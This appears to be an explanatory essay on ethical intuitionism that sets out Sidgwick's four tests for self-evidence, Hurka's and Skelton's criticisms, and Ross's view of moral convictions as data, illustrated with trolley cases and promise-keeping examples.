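# How ethical intuitionists tell genuine moral intuitions from mere reactions

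## What is a moral intuition, and what can be mistaken for one?

Ethical intuitionism is the view that a person can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without having inferred them from anything else. British philosophers developed it from the late seventeenth century onwards, and its best-known modern defenders include Henry Sidgwick, G. E. Moore, H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross. Intuitionists rely on moral intuitions, states of mind in which a person believes a moral claim, or the claim seems true to them, without inference. Philosophers dispute whether an intuition is a belief or a seeming. Impulses, habits, prejudices and strong feelings also seem to arise without inference, so an intuitionist needs some way of telling them apart from genuine intuitions.

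### Four standard examples

Much of the modern discussion is about imaginary cases in which someone could kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot devised the original trolley problem, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the cases the form that philosophers mostly use now.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Foot's version, the choice falls to the trolley's driver instead of a bystander. Everybody Thomson asked about the driver agreed that he may turn the trolley, and some thought he must. She held that the bystander may turn it too, though she expected some people to feel more uncomfortable about that.

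In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to shove him over the railing into its path, which would kill him and save the five. Everybody she asked rejected shoving him.

A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs, and he declines. Everybody again answered no when asked whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway.

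Thomson was describing the people she happened to ask. A New Statesman columnist (2025) makes the more cautious claim that most people approve of pulling the lever and most reject pushing the man. On either account, the verdicts differ even though every case weighs one death against five. Philosophers use such verdicts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* entry gives the surgeon as a standard example. Act utilitarianism is the theory that an action is right if and only if it maximises well-being, which implies that the surgeon should operate. The conviction that he may not operate therefore counts against the theory, unless it is only squeamishness.

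The remaining example is the general claim that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) called this a prima facie duty, meaning a moral consideration that always counts but that others can outweigh. He thought he could rightly break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if he needed to help the victims of an accident, but that he ought to keep a promise if keeping it and breaking it would do equal amounts of good. He found the claim "as self-evident as anything could be" and admitted that he could not prove it to a reader who doubted it, but could only ask the reader to reflect again.

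### Without inference

A belief rests on inference when its justification comes from other beliefs. For example, someone might conclude that a tax is unjust because it falls mainly on the poor and such taxes are unjust. Their conclusion is justified only if they are justified in accepting both premises. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs can be justified without support from other beliefs.

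Sidgwick argues in *Methods of Ethics* that even an opponent of intuitionism needs at least one moral intuition. Take hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only reasonable ultimate end of action. Observation could show at most that people always pursue pleasure, not that they ought to. So the hedonist must either know the principle immediately or infer it from premises that include something known immediately. The argument also clears up an ambiguity in the word "intuitionism", which has often meant the doctrine that certain kinds of act, such as telling the truth, are binding whatever their consequences. A utilitarian must reject that doctrine but can accept the intuitionist view of moral knowledge, as Sidgwick did.

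A belief held "without inference" can still take thought, since a person may have to reflect for some time before understanding a claim properly. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke also follows the philosopher Robert Audi in holding that a claim may need no proof and still have one. Lack of inference cannot be enough to define an intuition, because people also see that it is raining, or remember locking the car, without inferring it.

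Many intuitionists have held that the moral claims known in this way are self-evident. On Audi's account, which Bedke treats as the standard one, a self-evident claim is a truth that a person can be justified in believing just by understanding it adequately. Self-evidence differs from obviousness. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall when dropped, but to be justified in believing this, a person needs some experience of falling objects as well as an understanding of the sentence. Conversely, it is self-evident that one man can be both the father and the grandfather of the same child, yet most people have to stop and work out how (the mother would be his own daughter). Unlike self-evidence, obviousness also varies from person to person.

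The philosopher Sarah McGrath uses the example of the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. Nearly everybody finds this obvious, but someone could understand the claim perfectly and have no justification for believing it, for instance because they had never learned what smoking does to the lungs. So a moral claim is not self-evident just because it strikes everybody as plainly true, nor does some people's doubt by itself show that it isn't.

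### What passes for an intuition

In a later chapter of *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick warned that people often mistake other states of mind for moral intuitions. He listed blind impulses, vague feelings of preference, conclusions of rapid and half-unconscious reasoning, and current opinions that look self-evident because they are familiar.

Someone on the footbridge may recoil from laying hands on a stranger before having any thought about right and wrong, which is an impulse. A vague sentiment is less urgent, but people can also feel it about an option without any claim seeming true to them. Thomson describes something close to this in a variant of the switch case where the side track loops back towards the five, so that turning the trolley saves them only because the one man's body stops it. Some people feel more uneasy about this version. Thomson thought that an extra stretch of track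 could hardly make a major moral difference, and concluded that the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley despite the discomfort. If she was right, the unease was a feeling about the case that didn't indicate what is permissible.

Half-unconscious reasoning is harder to tell from an intuition. A person who condemns pushing the man may have assumed, without noticing, that one body could never stop a trolley. The verdict is then a conclusion based on an assumption that the story rules out. Familiar opinion may be the hardest to tell apart, because a claim someone has heard since childhood can feel exactly like one they have understood. A person raised to believe that promises are sacred might find Ross's principle undeniable only because of that upbringing.

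In ordinary speech, people also call hunches intuitions. A parent may have an "intuition" that their child is innocent of a crime, and an experienced nurse may have one that a newborn has an infection. The nurse's hunches may well be reliable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats hunches as a different kind of state from the intuitions philosophers rely on when they judge an imaginary case or a general principle.

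Sidgwick thought that only introspection could settle whether a person really has a moral intuition, but that introspection is fallible. He recommended more careful reflection, helped by conversation with other people and, to a lesser degree, by asking how the apparent intuition arose. The person who may be mistaken is still the judge, and critics of intuitionism object to roughly this.

### Mill's complaint

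John Stuart Mill made the best-known version of the criticism in his *Autobiography*, published in 1873, a year before the first edition of Sidgwick's book. He objected to the idea that people can know truths about the world outside their minds by intuition, without observation or experience. He called this idea "the great intellectual support of false doctrines and bad institutions" and wrote that "there never was such an instrument devised for consecrating all deep-seated prejudices." Once people accept it, he argued, they no longer have to give reasons for any entrenched belief or intense feeling whose origin they have forgotten, because they treat the strength of their conviction as justification enough.

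The complaint is sound against anyone who treats certainty as proof, but the leading intuitionists may not have done so. Hurka, in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, defends them against the charge of presenting personal prejudice as universal truth. Moore wrote that people can grasp a false proposition in every way in which they can grasp a true one, and thought that other people's disagreement should lower one's confidence. Prichard did not think that the self-evident was easy to reach. Hurka does concede that these philosophers relied on the common moral opinion of their time and seldom proposed significant reforms to it. This concession supports Mill, because comparing one's convictions with those of one's contemporaries removes private prejudices but not shared ones.

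But Mill was a hedonist, and if Sidgwick was right that observation cannot show that anyone ought to pursue pleasure, Mill's ethics also needs a starting point that experience does not supply. In that case, the dispute is about which intuitions to trust and why.

### The psychologists' use of the word

Psychologists use the word "intuition" differently. The best-known example is Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which *Social intuitionists answer six questions about moral psychology* (Haidt and Björklund, 2008) revisits. According to the model, most moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and conscious reasoning usually follows to defend them. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development* gives Haidt's 2001 definition, in which a moral judgment, coloured by a feeling of good or bad, appears suddenly in consciousness without the person being aware of having searched,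 weighed evidence or inferred a conclusion. Haidt later described what appears as simply an evaluative feeling.

This definition concerns how a response arises and leaves open whether the person has any justification for it. It therefore covers some of the states that Sidgwick wanted to exclude, such as rapid, half-unconscious reasoning, since the person need only be unaware of the steps. An intuition in the philosophers' sense can also come slowly and without feeling. For example, a reader may need a moment before it seems true that whatever is better than the better of two things is also better than the worse one, and is unlikely to feel anything about it. For this reason, Bedke objects to equating intuitions with the output of fast, automatic thinking, which also produces hunches and impulses. Lacewing sees more overlap, and holds that Haidt and the philosophers who compare moral judgment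 to perception are describing the same phenomenon in different terms. That is plausible for a verdict as emotionally charged as the one about the footbridge.

One of Haidt's findings shows why the difference matters. Researchers told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, using contraception, in secret, with no harm to either of them or their relationship. People judged it wrong and cited birth defects or psychological harm, which the story had excluded. When those reasons failed, they kept the judgment. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

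Haidt's result does not prove that such judgments are mere reactions. If some moral beliefs need no inference, people who hold them will sometimes have no supporting reason to offer, as Ross had none for his claim about promises. It looks worse for Haidt's subjects that they did offer reasons, and that those reasons were false of the case. Their judgment may have begun as a half-conscious inference about harm, as disgust, or as something they had always been taught. It may also have been an intuition in the philosophers' sense. They could have been unable to defend it in any of these cases.

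### Defining conditions and quality tests

Sidgwick separated three questions about intuitions that are often confused: whether a person has an apparently immediate moral judgment, whether that judgment is valid, and where it came from. When he called a judgment intuitive, he meant only that its truth is "apparently known immediately", whereas some writers had treated intuitions as true by definition. He expected many intuitions to contain errors, as visual perceptions do.

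Two sorts of criterion follow from this. A defining condition is one that a mental state must meet to count as a moral intuition at all, such as not being inferred. Quality tests are grounds for giving some intuitions more weight than others, and they include whether the person is calm, grasps the claim precisely and agrees with other careful people. Sidgwick's four tests include both sorts, and later philosophers have not always made clear which sort they were proposing.

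If a moral intuition must be true by definition, then no intuition can be mistaken, because whenever a conviction proves false, its defender can say it was never a genuine intuition. This protects the theory but doesn't help a person facing a hard case, who cannot tell in advance which of their convictions will prove false.

Meeting the definition of a moral intuition does not by itself make a state very trustworthy. Imagine a slave-owner who is certain that some people are fit to be owned. If he is only repeating what his father taught him, he has a borrowed opinion, not an intuition. But if he has thought about the claim for himself and it still seems true to him, immediately and without argument, he does have a moral intuition. It is a very bad one, and it takes a quality test to show what is wrong with it. Mill's complaint covers both cases, and an intuitionist has to answer it differently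 in each.

Even an intuition that does well on such tests gives only provisional support. Philosophers call a reason to give up a belief a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is evidence that its source is unreliable. For example, someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red has an undercutting defeater if they learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Sidgwick did not use the term, but he had undercutting defeaters in mind when he argued that identifying the causes of a moral judgment discredits it only if causes of that kind tend to produce false beliefs.

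## What are Sidgwick's four tests, and what passes them?

Sidgwick set out his tests in Book III of *Methods of Ethics*, after ten chapters in which he had tried to state exactly which moral rules ordinary people accept. He wanted to know whether any of those rules could serve as a starting point for a systematic ethics. He gave four conditions for a claim that seems self-evident:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
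2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims that the person accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whose judgment the person has as much reason to trust as their own.

Sidgwick wrote that a claim that fully met all four tests would have "the highest degree of certainty attainable", and that the premises of any trustworthy reasoning must come close to meeting them. He did not say that a claim that met them all would have to be true. Descartes thought people could avoid all error by accepting only what they clearly and distinctly apprehended. Sidgwick thought this check was useful but did not protect completely against error.

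Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, notes that Sidgwick requires reflection to establish the claim's self-evidence, which seems to make the other conditions unnecessary. Hurka thinks Sidgwick meant only that reflection should establish that the claim really does appear self-evident. On this reading, reflection checks a defining condition, while consistency and agreement are quality tests. Clarity matters for both, because people can't have the understanding an intuition requires unless they know what the claim means.

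Hurka also objects that the procedure is hardly "immediate". A person has to examine their own mind, compare the claim with their other beliefs and find out what other people think, which looks like a good deal of inference. Skelton (2010) suggests an answer in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, where he argues that the conditions help to remove errors but add nothing to the justification of the claims that survive. In the same way, someone who checks that no red lamp is shining on a wall still learns the wall's colour by looking at it.

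### Clear terms

Sidgwick required clear terms because people can all agree to a vague sentence while each understands it differently. His most familiar example is the Golden Rule, that people should do to others as they would have others do to them. Sidgwick called it "obviously unprecise". Someone might want another person's help in doing wrong and be willing to return the favour, and under the rule, both would be right to help. It can also be right to treat people in ways they may not treat us, because differences in circumstances can matter. A parent may send a child to bed, for instance, but the child may not do the same to the parent. Sidgwick thought the Golden Rule contained a self-evident principle, but one narrower than the familiar wording.

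### Reflection, honour and etiquette

Reflection is meant to expose impulses and familiar opinions that people mistake for intuitions. Sidgwick thought ethics needed this test more than other subjects did, because people tend to call whatever they desire desirable and to approve of conduct that gives them keen pleasure.

Sidgwick also wanted people to notice when a rule really comes from an outside authority. Nobody mistakes their knowledge of the law for moral insight, because they know that it comes from statutes and law reports. Customary rules, such as the code of honour and the rules of etiquette, are harder to recognise. Most people in his society could see at a glance what was honourable or polite, as clearly as they saw what was right, and felt an impulse to conform without wanting any further reason. These convictions therefore seemed like intuitions. Yet on reflection people would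 admit that the custom of polite society settles what is good manners, and that the opinion of "well-bred persons" settles what the code of honour requires. That opinion could dishonour a man whose conduct was blameless or even admirable.

So part of the test is checking whether a judgment depends on custom or society's approval. A guest may feel that it is wrong to start eating before her host does, but if she imagines the custom changing, she would expect to feel free to start. If she imagines a society that approves of torturing prisoners, she will probably still think it wrong.

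This method will not expose every convention. A gentleman might believe that a man ought to answer an insult with a challenge to a duel, whatever anyone else thinks. Because he does not treat other people's opinion as the final authority, he could reflect for a long time and keep his conviction. Sidgwick saw part of the problem. He observed that people can generally find something conventional in the morality of others, even others of their own age and country, and should therefore suspect the same of their own. But the only way he offered to find it was to examine rigorously any rule that one obeys out of habit. Experiments are needed to find out how often reflection changes people's verdicts.

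### Consistency and agreement

If two claims contradict each other, at least one of them is false, however evident both may seem. Sidgwick complained that writers on ethics often put such conflicts aside to solve later. He thought that a claim involved in a conflict may no longer seem self-evident once someone has added the necessary qualification. The claim may also turn out to follow from a deeper principle, even though the person thought it was independent. Skelton adds that the test involves working out what the claims imply, since two principles may conflict only in their consequences.

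Failing the consistency test shows that there is a mistake but not which claim is wrong. Hurka finds the test compelling when it compares apparently self-evident claims only with each other. Sidgwick sometimes wrote as if such claims had to be consistent with all of a person's beliefs on the subject. Hurka finds this less plausible, since an ordinary belief should presumably give way to a self-evident one.

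Checking for agreement can reveal errors that a person could not discover by examining their own mind. Sidgwick reasoned that truth is the same for everybody, so when two people contradict each other, one of them has made a mistake. He thought that a person with no more reason to suspect the other's judgment than their own should become neutral for the time being, though philosophers still dispute this argument. On his view, a person can still dismiss a denial by showing, for example, that the other person has misunderstood the claim.

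But agreement does not make a claim self-evident. Someone who believes a claim only because everybody else does has neither an intuition nor a proof, although Sidgwick thought most people had only such agreement to rely on. Skelton notes that Sidgwick applied the same rule to his own principles. Sidgwick said he would have been less confident of them if Kant or the English philosopher Samuel Clarke had rejected them, but he did not say that their agreement gave him an additional reason to believe them.

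### The duty to keep promises

Sidgwick thought that if any common moral rule was self-evident, it was probably the duty to keep promises, which seemed to him simpler and more definite than the other rules he had examined. To define the duty, he compared promising with merely stating an intention. A man who announces that he will give up alcohol for a year, and has a drink after a week, is at worst ridiculous. If he had promised, people would blame him as untrustworthy. Sidgwick concluded that the duty is to meet expectations one has deliberately raised in someone else, and that a promise is complete only if both people understand it in the same way.

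Suppose a woman promises to lend her brother £10,000 next spring so that he can open a café. Sidgwick expected everybody, on reflection, to accept three qualifications to the rule that we should keep our promises. She owes her brother what they both understood by the promise, he can release her from it, and it does not cancel a definite obligation she already had, such as a debt due on the same day. Without this last qualification, people could escape any duty by promising not to do it. Few people would think of these qualifications unprompted, but Sidgwick did not count this against the rule. Most people could not define a circle either, but when they hear that every point on its edge is the same distance from the centre, they recognise what they had always meant by perfect roundness.

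So far the rule has become more precise, and everyone still agrees with it. But when Sidgwick asked whether the obligation is "intuitively seen to be independent and certain", he answered only that it seems so to unreflective common sense. People soon disagree when the cases get harder.

Fraud is one of them. If the woman made it a condition of the loan that her brother had signed a lease, and he hasn't, she is free. If she set no condition but would never have promised without his false statement that he had signed, most people would probably still say she is free. But the lie may have been only one of several things that persuaded her, or he may have told no lie and merely kept quiet about an earlier bankruptcy. Sidgwick found common sense doubtful on all these points. He noted that the law allows some concealment, since in most sales the seller need not point out defects, but he didn't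 think this settled the moral question.

Circumstances may also change. If the woman loses her job before the spring, probably everyone would agree that her brother ought to release her. If he refuses, some people think she must still pay, while others think such a large change cancels the promise. Some of those others might add that people always make promises on the understanding that things will stay much the same. Sidgwick objected that such an understanding would make the duty far less definite.

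Now suppose the brother dies during the winter, after asking her to put the money into the café whatever happens, and a new road then takes away its customers. He can no longer release her from the promise. Most people would try to work out what he would have wanted, but that is hard to infer from what he wanted in very different circumstances. So some say she should do exactly what she promised, and others say the obligation has lapsed.

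Finally, perhaps only her opinion has changed, and she now believes the café will ruin him. Nobody thinks a promise could oblige her to give him something she knows is poison, even if he is convinced it is wholesome food. Sidgwick could find no agreed point between the poison and the bad investment at which she should stop deferring to his judgment. He met the same problem when keeping a promise would harm the promiser far more than it would benefit the other person. Many conscientious people would break the promise in an extreme case, but they could not say exactly how extreme the case must be.

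Sidgwick thought that some of these answers might win a clear majority, but that none would win a consensus. He attributed people's confidence that promises ought to be kept to "inadvertence", because they have not considered such cases. The simple rule wins general agreement but isn't clear, while the precise versions are clear but disputed, and too complicated to seem self-evident. Sidgwick reached similar results for other common duties, including truthfulness, where most people allow some lies to children, invalids and robbers.

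Sidgwick had a second argument about promises. If the duty to keep a promise depends on expectations that the promiser has raised, then its strength seems to depend on how much harm disappointing them would do. People then become reluctant to say that someone must keep a promise when keeping it would do much more harm than breaking it. He took this as a sign that the rule derives from utilitarianism.

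The first argument depends heavily on his report of what conscientious people would say, as he had not conducted a survey. Disagreement about hard cases also does not show that people are wrong about easy ones. Geographers may disagree about whether a certain hill is a mountain without doubting that Everest is one.

Hurka considers a defence of this sort but is not satisfied with it. Sidgwick had argued that if people really intuit a principle, the intuition should include its limits. Hurka agrees that this is a serious difficulty for anyone who compares moral principles with mathematical ones, since people who know a mathematical truth know it in a precise form. Ross tried to answer this by saying that a promise is limited by the conditions both parties accepted, if only tacitly. But people disagree about what counts as tacit acceptance. Ross thought it enough that the other person would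 have agreed to a condition if the promiser had mentioned it, while others may say that this person must actually have accepted it.

Sidgwick thought that common-sense morality could be "perfectly adequate to give practical guidance to common people in common circumstances", and he did not conclude that people should stop keeping their promises. Skorupski (2001) describes an interpretation on which Sidgwick was claiming only that intuitionists cannot make ordinary moral knowledge scientific by their own method alone.

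### The axioms of justice, prudence and benevolence

Sidgwick did think that a few abstract principles were really self-evident, and he called them axioms.

The axiom of justice is the part of the Golden Rule that passes Sidgwick's tests. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must give a reasonable ground for the different treatment.

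The axiom of prudence is that we have no reason to care more about one moment than another merely because it comes earlier. A person may still prefer a present good to a future one because it is more certain.

Sidgwick derives the axiom of benevolence from two other claims. The first is that no individual's good is more important than anyone else's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. Each person is therefore bound to care about anyone else's good as much as their own, unless the other person's good is smaller or harder for them to know or achieve.

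Sidgwick found these principles as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equal wholes. The claim that he ought to keep his promises, even if true, seemed to him to need further justification. He also thought nobody had ever offered a theory that people's belief in these principles came from causes that tended to make it false.

Sidgwick admitted that the axioms do not tell anyone what to do in a particular case. The three axioms also do not produce utilitarianism by themselves. Skelton (2008), in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, counts six intuitions in the full argument, including the claims that happiness is the only ultimate good and that more pleasure is preferable to less. The claim about happiness does especially badly on the test of agreement, since Sidgwick knew that many people rejected it. When the philosopher T. H. Green rejected it, Sidgwick repeated his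 arguments and criticised Green's own view. As Skelton says, this hardly shows that Green was more likely than Sidgwick to be mistaken.

### Can prudence and benevolence both be true?

As Sidgwick words it, the axiom of prudence is only about how to treat different times in a life. Someone who gives away everything they own does not violate it, as long as they weigh every year equally. Skelton therefore considers it consistent with both utilitarianism and rational egoism, the theory that a rational person pursues their own greatest happiness. Hurka thinks Sidgwick also meant it as an instruction to seek one's own good, partly because Sidgwick later restates it that way.

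On either reading, Sidgwick ended up with two convictions that conflict. In his final chapter he argues that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", so each person has a special concern with their own life. He says that a man may accept the axiom of benevolence and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. Sidgwick says he holds this view himself.

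Suppose a woman can either keep her savings for a comfortable old age or use them to relieve much greater suffering among strangers. According to the axiom of benevolence, she ought to give the money away, but according to the principle about sacrifice, it would be irrational to do so. If both are final verdicts, they cannot both be right. By Sidgwick's own consistency test, the conflict is "absolute proof" that at least one of the principles needs qualification. He openly called this a contradiction between apparent intuitions, but he could not decide which to give up.

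Sidgwick thought that the conflict between egoism and benevolence would disappear if God rewarded virtue in an afterlife. Hurka reports that Moore and C. D. Broad found this baffling, because the two principles would still give different reasons for acting even if they recommended the same acts. But the man Sidgwick describes in his final chapter is not quite an egoist, since he accepts that other people's happiness gives him a reason to act and refuses only to be worse off in the end. He could follow both principles in a world where doing good never made anyone worse off overall. Sidgwick's solution makes sense on this reading, but without such an afterlife the two principles conflict and so fail the consistency test.

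Skelton thinks Sidgwick should also have had trouble with the agreement test. Sidgwick continued to affirm the axiom of benevolence, though he knew that egoists rejected it and that he could not convince them. His rule required him to be neutral about the axiom if he had no more reason to suspect their judgment than his own.

### Hurka's charge of a double standard

Hurka accuses Sidgwick of judging the rules of common-sense morality much more harshly than his own axioms. Sidgwick's target was deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Hurka thinks Sidgwick attacked only an absolute version, on which a person must tell the truth or keep a promise whatever happens. On a moderate version, such duties can give way when enough is at stake.

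Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which Sidgwick did not clearly have, makes the moderate version possible. In Ross's accident case, the promise counts in favour of meeting the friend and the victims' need counts in favour of staying. These claims would contradict each other only if each were a final verdict on what to do. Sidgwick treated such conflicts as contradictions. He demanded that the rules be restated with exceptions, then rejected them partly because the exceptions made them complicated and controversial.

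Hurka's other main complaints concern the way that Sidgwick tested the axioms:

- He objected that nobody can weigh common-sense duties precisely against each other, but he admitted that he could compare even his own pleasures only roughly, and did not treat this as a reason to reject hedonism.
- He objected to the vague limits of common-sense duties, but he also recognised that utilitarians have to choose between the greatest total happiness and the greatest average happiness, and the right choice is not self-evident.
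- He cited only Clarke and Kant as evidence of agreement on the axioms. Kant believed that helping others is one duty among several and that it does not permit lying or killing.

The example of Kant leads to what Hurka considers Sidgwick's central mistake. On a weak reading, the axiom of benevolence means that other people's good always counts. Most people would agree, but this doesn't establish utilitarianism, because other duties might outweigh other people's good. On a strong reading, the axiom means that a person must always do what is best for everybody. It would then permit killing one person whenever this brought slightly greater benefits to others, and few people find that self-evident. Hurka argues that Sidgwick used the strong reading to draw conclusions from the axiom and the weak one to claim that it was generally accepted.

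He adds that Sidgwick did not look for counterexamples to the axiom of prudence either. Derek Parfit later supplied one, in which a patient with temporary amnesia learns that he either had a long and very painful operation yesterday or will have a shorter and less painful one today. The patient will hope he had the long one yesterday, although this means more pain in his life as a whole, and this hope does not seem unreasonable.

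Sidgwick's defenders point out that he asked only that premises "approximately" meet his conditions, so he could prefer one principle to another because it came closer. This helps with the complaints about vagueness, because any plausible deontologist accepts some duty to do good, and so must choose between total and average happiness as well as settle the limits of promises and the other duties. The point about approximation does not help with the contradiction between prudence and benevolence, because Sidgwick did not treat contradiction as a matter of degree.

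A defender can also say that the idea of a prima facie duty gives little help to someone with a hard decision, because it tells them only that both duties count, while utilitarians at least have a principle for deciding between them. Hurka has the stronger argument here. He replies that there may be a truth about the weight of each duty that people often cannot discover, as Ross thought. He also argues that common sense does not weigh duties by their effects on happiness. For example, most people believe that someone who has harmed another person should compensate that person before doing an equal or even slightly larger favour for a stranger. If people were implicitly following a principle of utility, they would always put the larger benefit first.

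The defenders have a stronger argument when they distinguish ignorance of facts from ignorance of morality. A utilitarian who cannot tell which of two acts will cause more pleasure lacks information, whereas a deontologist who cannot tell whether a promise to a dead man is binding may have all the information and still not know the answer. That gives some reason to doubt whether deontologists really intuit the duty. Hurka anticipates the distinction but says that Sidgwick never drew it and would have had to explain why it matters. Even if it does matter, it doesn't help the defenders with the choice between total and average happiness, because that is a moral question.

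The remaining defence is to accept the weak reading of benevolence. Sidgwick said he had shown that it was one moral axiom, not that it was "sole or supreme". To reach utilitarianism, he also needed there to be no competing axioms, which his examination of promises and the other duties was meant to show. Hurka objects that utilitarianism would then rest on a long and disputable argument instead of on self-evidence. He is right, but such an argument can still be a good one.

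Defenders sometimes add that common-sense morality has no unifying explanation. Sidgwick wrote that even if its rules fitted together perfectly, they would seem "an accidental aggregate of precepts". But unity is not one of the four conditions, and Ross would deny that morality has to have it.

Skelton defends Sidgwick as a consistent intuitionist, but agrees with Hurka that Sidgwick was much less rigorous with his own principles than with those of his rivals. Even the axiom of justice is not entirely clear because, as Skelton points out, Sidgwick never defines a "reasonable" ground for treating two people differently. A slave-owner could therefore accept the axiom and insist that he has such a ground.

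## Which moral convictions did Ross, Rawls and Audi accept as evidence?

Sidgwick's tests left him with a few abstract axioms and none of the everyday rules he had examined. Ross, John Rawls and Robert Audi, by contrast, all thought that some ordinary moral convictions are evidence that a moral theory has to fit. Ross relied on the convictions of a certain kind of person. Rawls also set conditions on the circumstances in which the person judges, and Audi set conditions on the belief itself.

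### Ross and the data of ethics

Ross thought that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of a science. A natural scientist should not build on what educated people think about nature before they have studied it. Those opinions are interpretations of what people have seen and heard, often bad ones, and the scientist can go back to the observations. Ross thought this was impossible in ethics, because people have no access to right and wrong except by thinking about them.

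Ross thought that people should give up a moral conviction only when it conflicts with other convictions that stand up better to reflection. Scientists dismiss illusions for a similar reason: a straight stick looks bent in water, but this conflicts with more accurate observations. Ross would not let a theory overrule a conviction just because the theory was simpler. To him, this was like asking people to disown their experience of beauty because it does not fit some theory of what can be beautiful.

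Ross used this method against Moore, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, with all other effects equal. Moore's theory implies that one should break the promise. Ross expected his readers to find, on reflection, that they did not believe this.

Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal, because people rely on promises and each broken one weakens their trust. Suppose keeping the promise does x good by strengthening trust, and breaking it does y harm by weakening trust. The totals are then 1,000 + x for keeping it and 1,001 − y for breaking it, so keeping it may well produce more good. Ross answered by increasing the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as one likes. After subtracting the harm to trust, the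 total for breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + z, which is larger by z, so the utilitarian must again recommend breaking it for a tiny gain. Ross also imagined two men dying together with nobody else around, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it could not affect public trust, but he thought it would still be a duty.

Ross regarded his main moral convictions, such as the conviction that a promise creates a claim, as "knowledge from the start", which philosophy does not have to prove. He regarded others as fallible opinions, because they depended on an imperfect study of whether some institution or type of action does more good than harm. The conviction that the state should ban gambling is probably an opinion of this sort. Ross said he had little difficulty telling the two kinds apart in his own case.

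That may have been optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) notes that Ross blamed most moral errors on rules of middling generality, not on fundamental principles. But he also suggested that some of people's strongest repulsions might be relics of a forgotten system of totems and fetishes, though the people who feel them hardly suspect it. If so, a person could easily mistake such a repulsion for a fundamental conviction.

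Ross corrected at least one widespread conviction. He called it a "very stubborn fact" that people are not ordinarily aware of any duty to get pleasure for themselves. Yet he thought that pleasure is good and that there is a duty to produce what is good, which together imply a duty to get pleasure for oneself. He explained the conflict by pointing out that most duties involve giving up some pleasure, so people come to think of duty and pleasure as incompatible. He found the question very difficult, but on balance he kept the two general convictions and gave up the ordinary one.

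### How a general duty becomes self-evident

Ross believed that the principles of prima facie duty are self-evident in the same way as mathematical axioms. A principle becomes evident without proof only to people who have "reached sufficient mental maturity" and given it enough attention.

Ross argued that people come to know moral principles through particular cases. They first see that there is something right about keeping one particular promise, and then about keeping another. Once they are mature enough to think in general terms, they see that this belongs to the nature of keeping any promise. Ross compared this to the way a child learns arithmetic. The child finds that two matches and another two make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire. After reflecting on several such discoveries, the child sees that it is in the nature of two and two to make four.

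Bedke describes this as something like "intuitive induction". Ordinary induction always leaves room for an exception, since someone who has seen a thousand white swans may still meet a black one. But a child who understands why two and two make four does not expect to find matches for which this is false, and Ross thought that a mature person grasps the duty to keep promises in a similar way.

Ross's requirement of maturity and attention is reasonable, but an intuitionist could use it to dismiss anyone who rejects a principle as not having thought about it for long enough. It works as a test only if people can check whether someone meets it without looking at that person's answer. They can do this to some extent, for example by asking whether the person can explain what a promise is and how it differs from a prediction. Moore would have passed any check of that kind, yet he denied that promises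 matter apart from the good that comes of keeping them.

### Why verdicts are only probable opinion

Ross did not claim that judgments about what someone should do overall are self-evident. Blanshard, in *Deontology*, gives the example of a person who owes money while their family is in extreme need. It is self-evident that the promise to repay and the family's need each count, but not which counts for more. Blanshard compares the outweighed claim with gravity, which still pulls on a rising balloon.

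Ross gave two reasons why the overall verdict on an act is not knowledge. First, it is not self-evident. When there are considerations both for and against an act, people know they might be weighing them wrongly, and even an act that seems to have nothing against it will probably help or harm many people in ways nobody can foresee. Second, the verdict does not follow logically from self-evident premises, because there is no principle for combining the considerations for and against the act. Ross compared this to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, since nobody works out by logic how beautiful the whole poem is.

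Ross's comparison with mathematics also fails here. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but keeping a promise does not guarantee that an act is right overall, since the act's other features may make it wrong.

For these decisions Ross borrowed a phrase from Aristotle, "the decision rests with perception". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* illustrates Aristotle's point with a stranger who sees a parent disciplining a child in public and can't tell whether the parent is being very stern or abusive. The stranger has to judge whether to step in, and no rule settles it. Ross thought that people who reflect on the claims involved are more likely to act rightly than people who act on a whim, but that they can expect no more than this better chance.

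It follows that nobody knows whether the bystander may turn the trolley. Similarly, Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, would not claim to know that pulling the lever is right, but would claim to know that pleasure is better than agony. Verdicts on cases may still be evidence, since many probable opinions can count heavily against a theory. Ross's argument about the 1,001 units does not depend on certainty about the case either. He was rejecting the claim that the best act is self-evidently the right one, so he needed only to show that this claim does not seem self-evident on reflection.

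### Is "well-educated" a fair filter?

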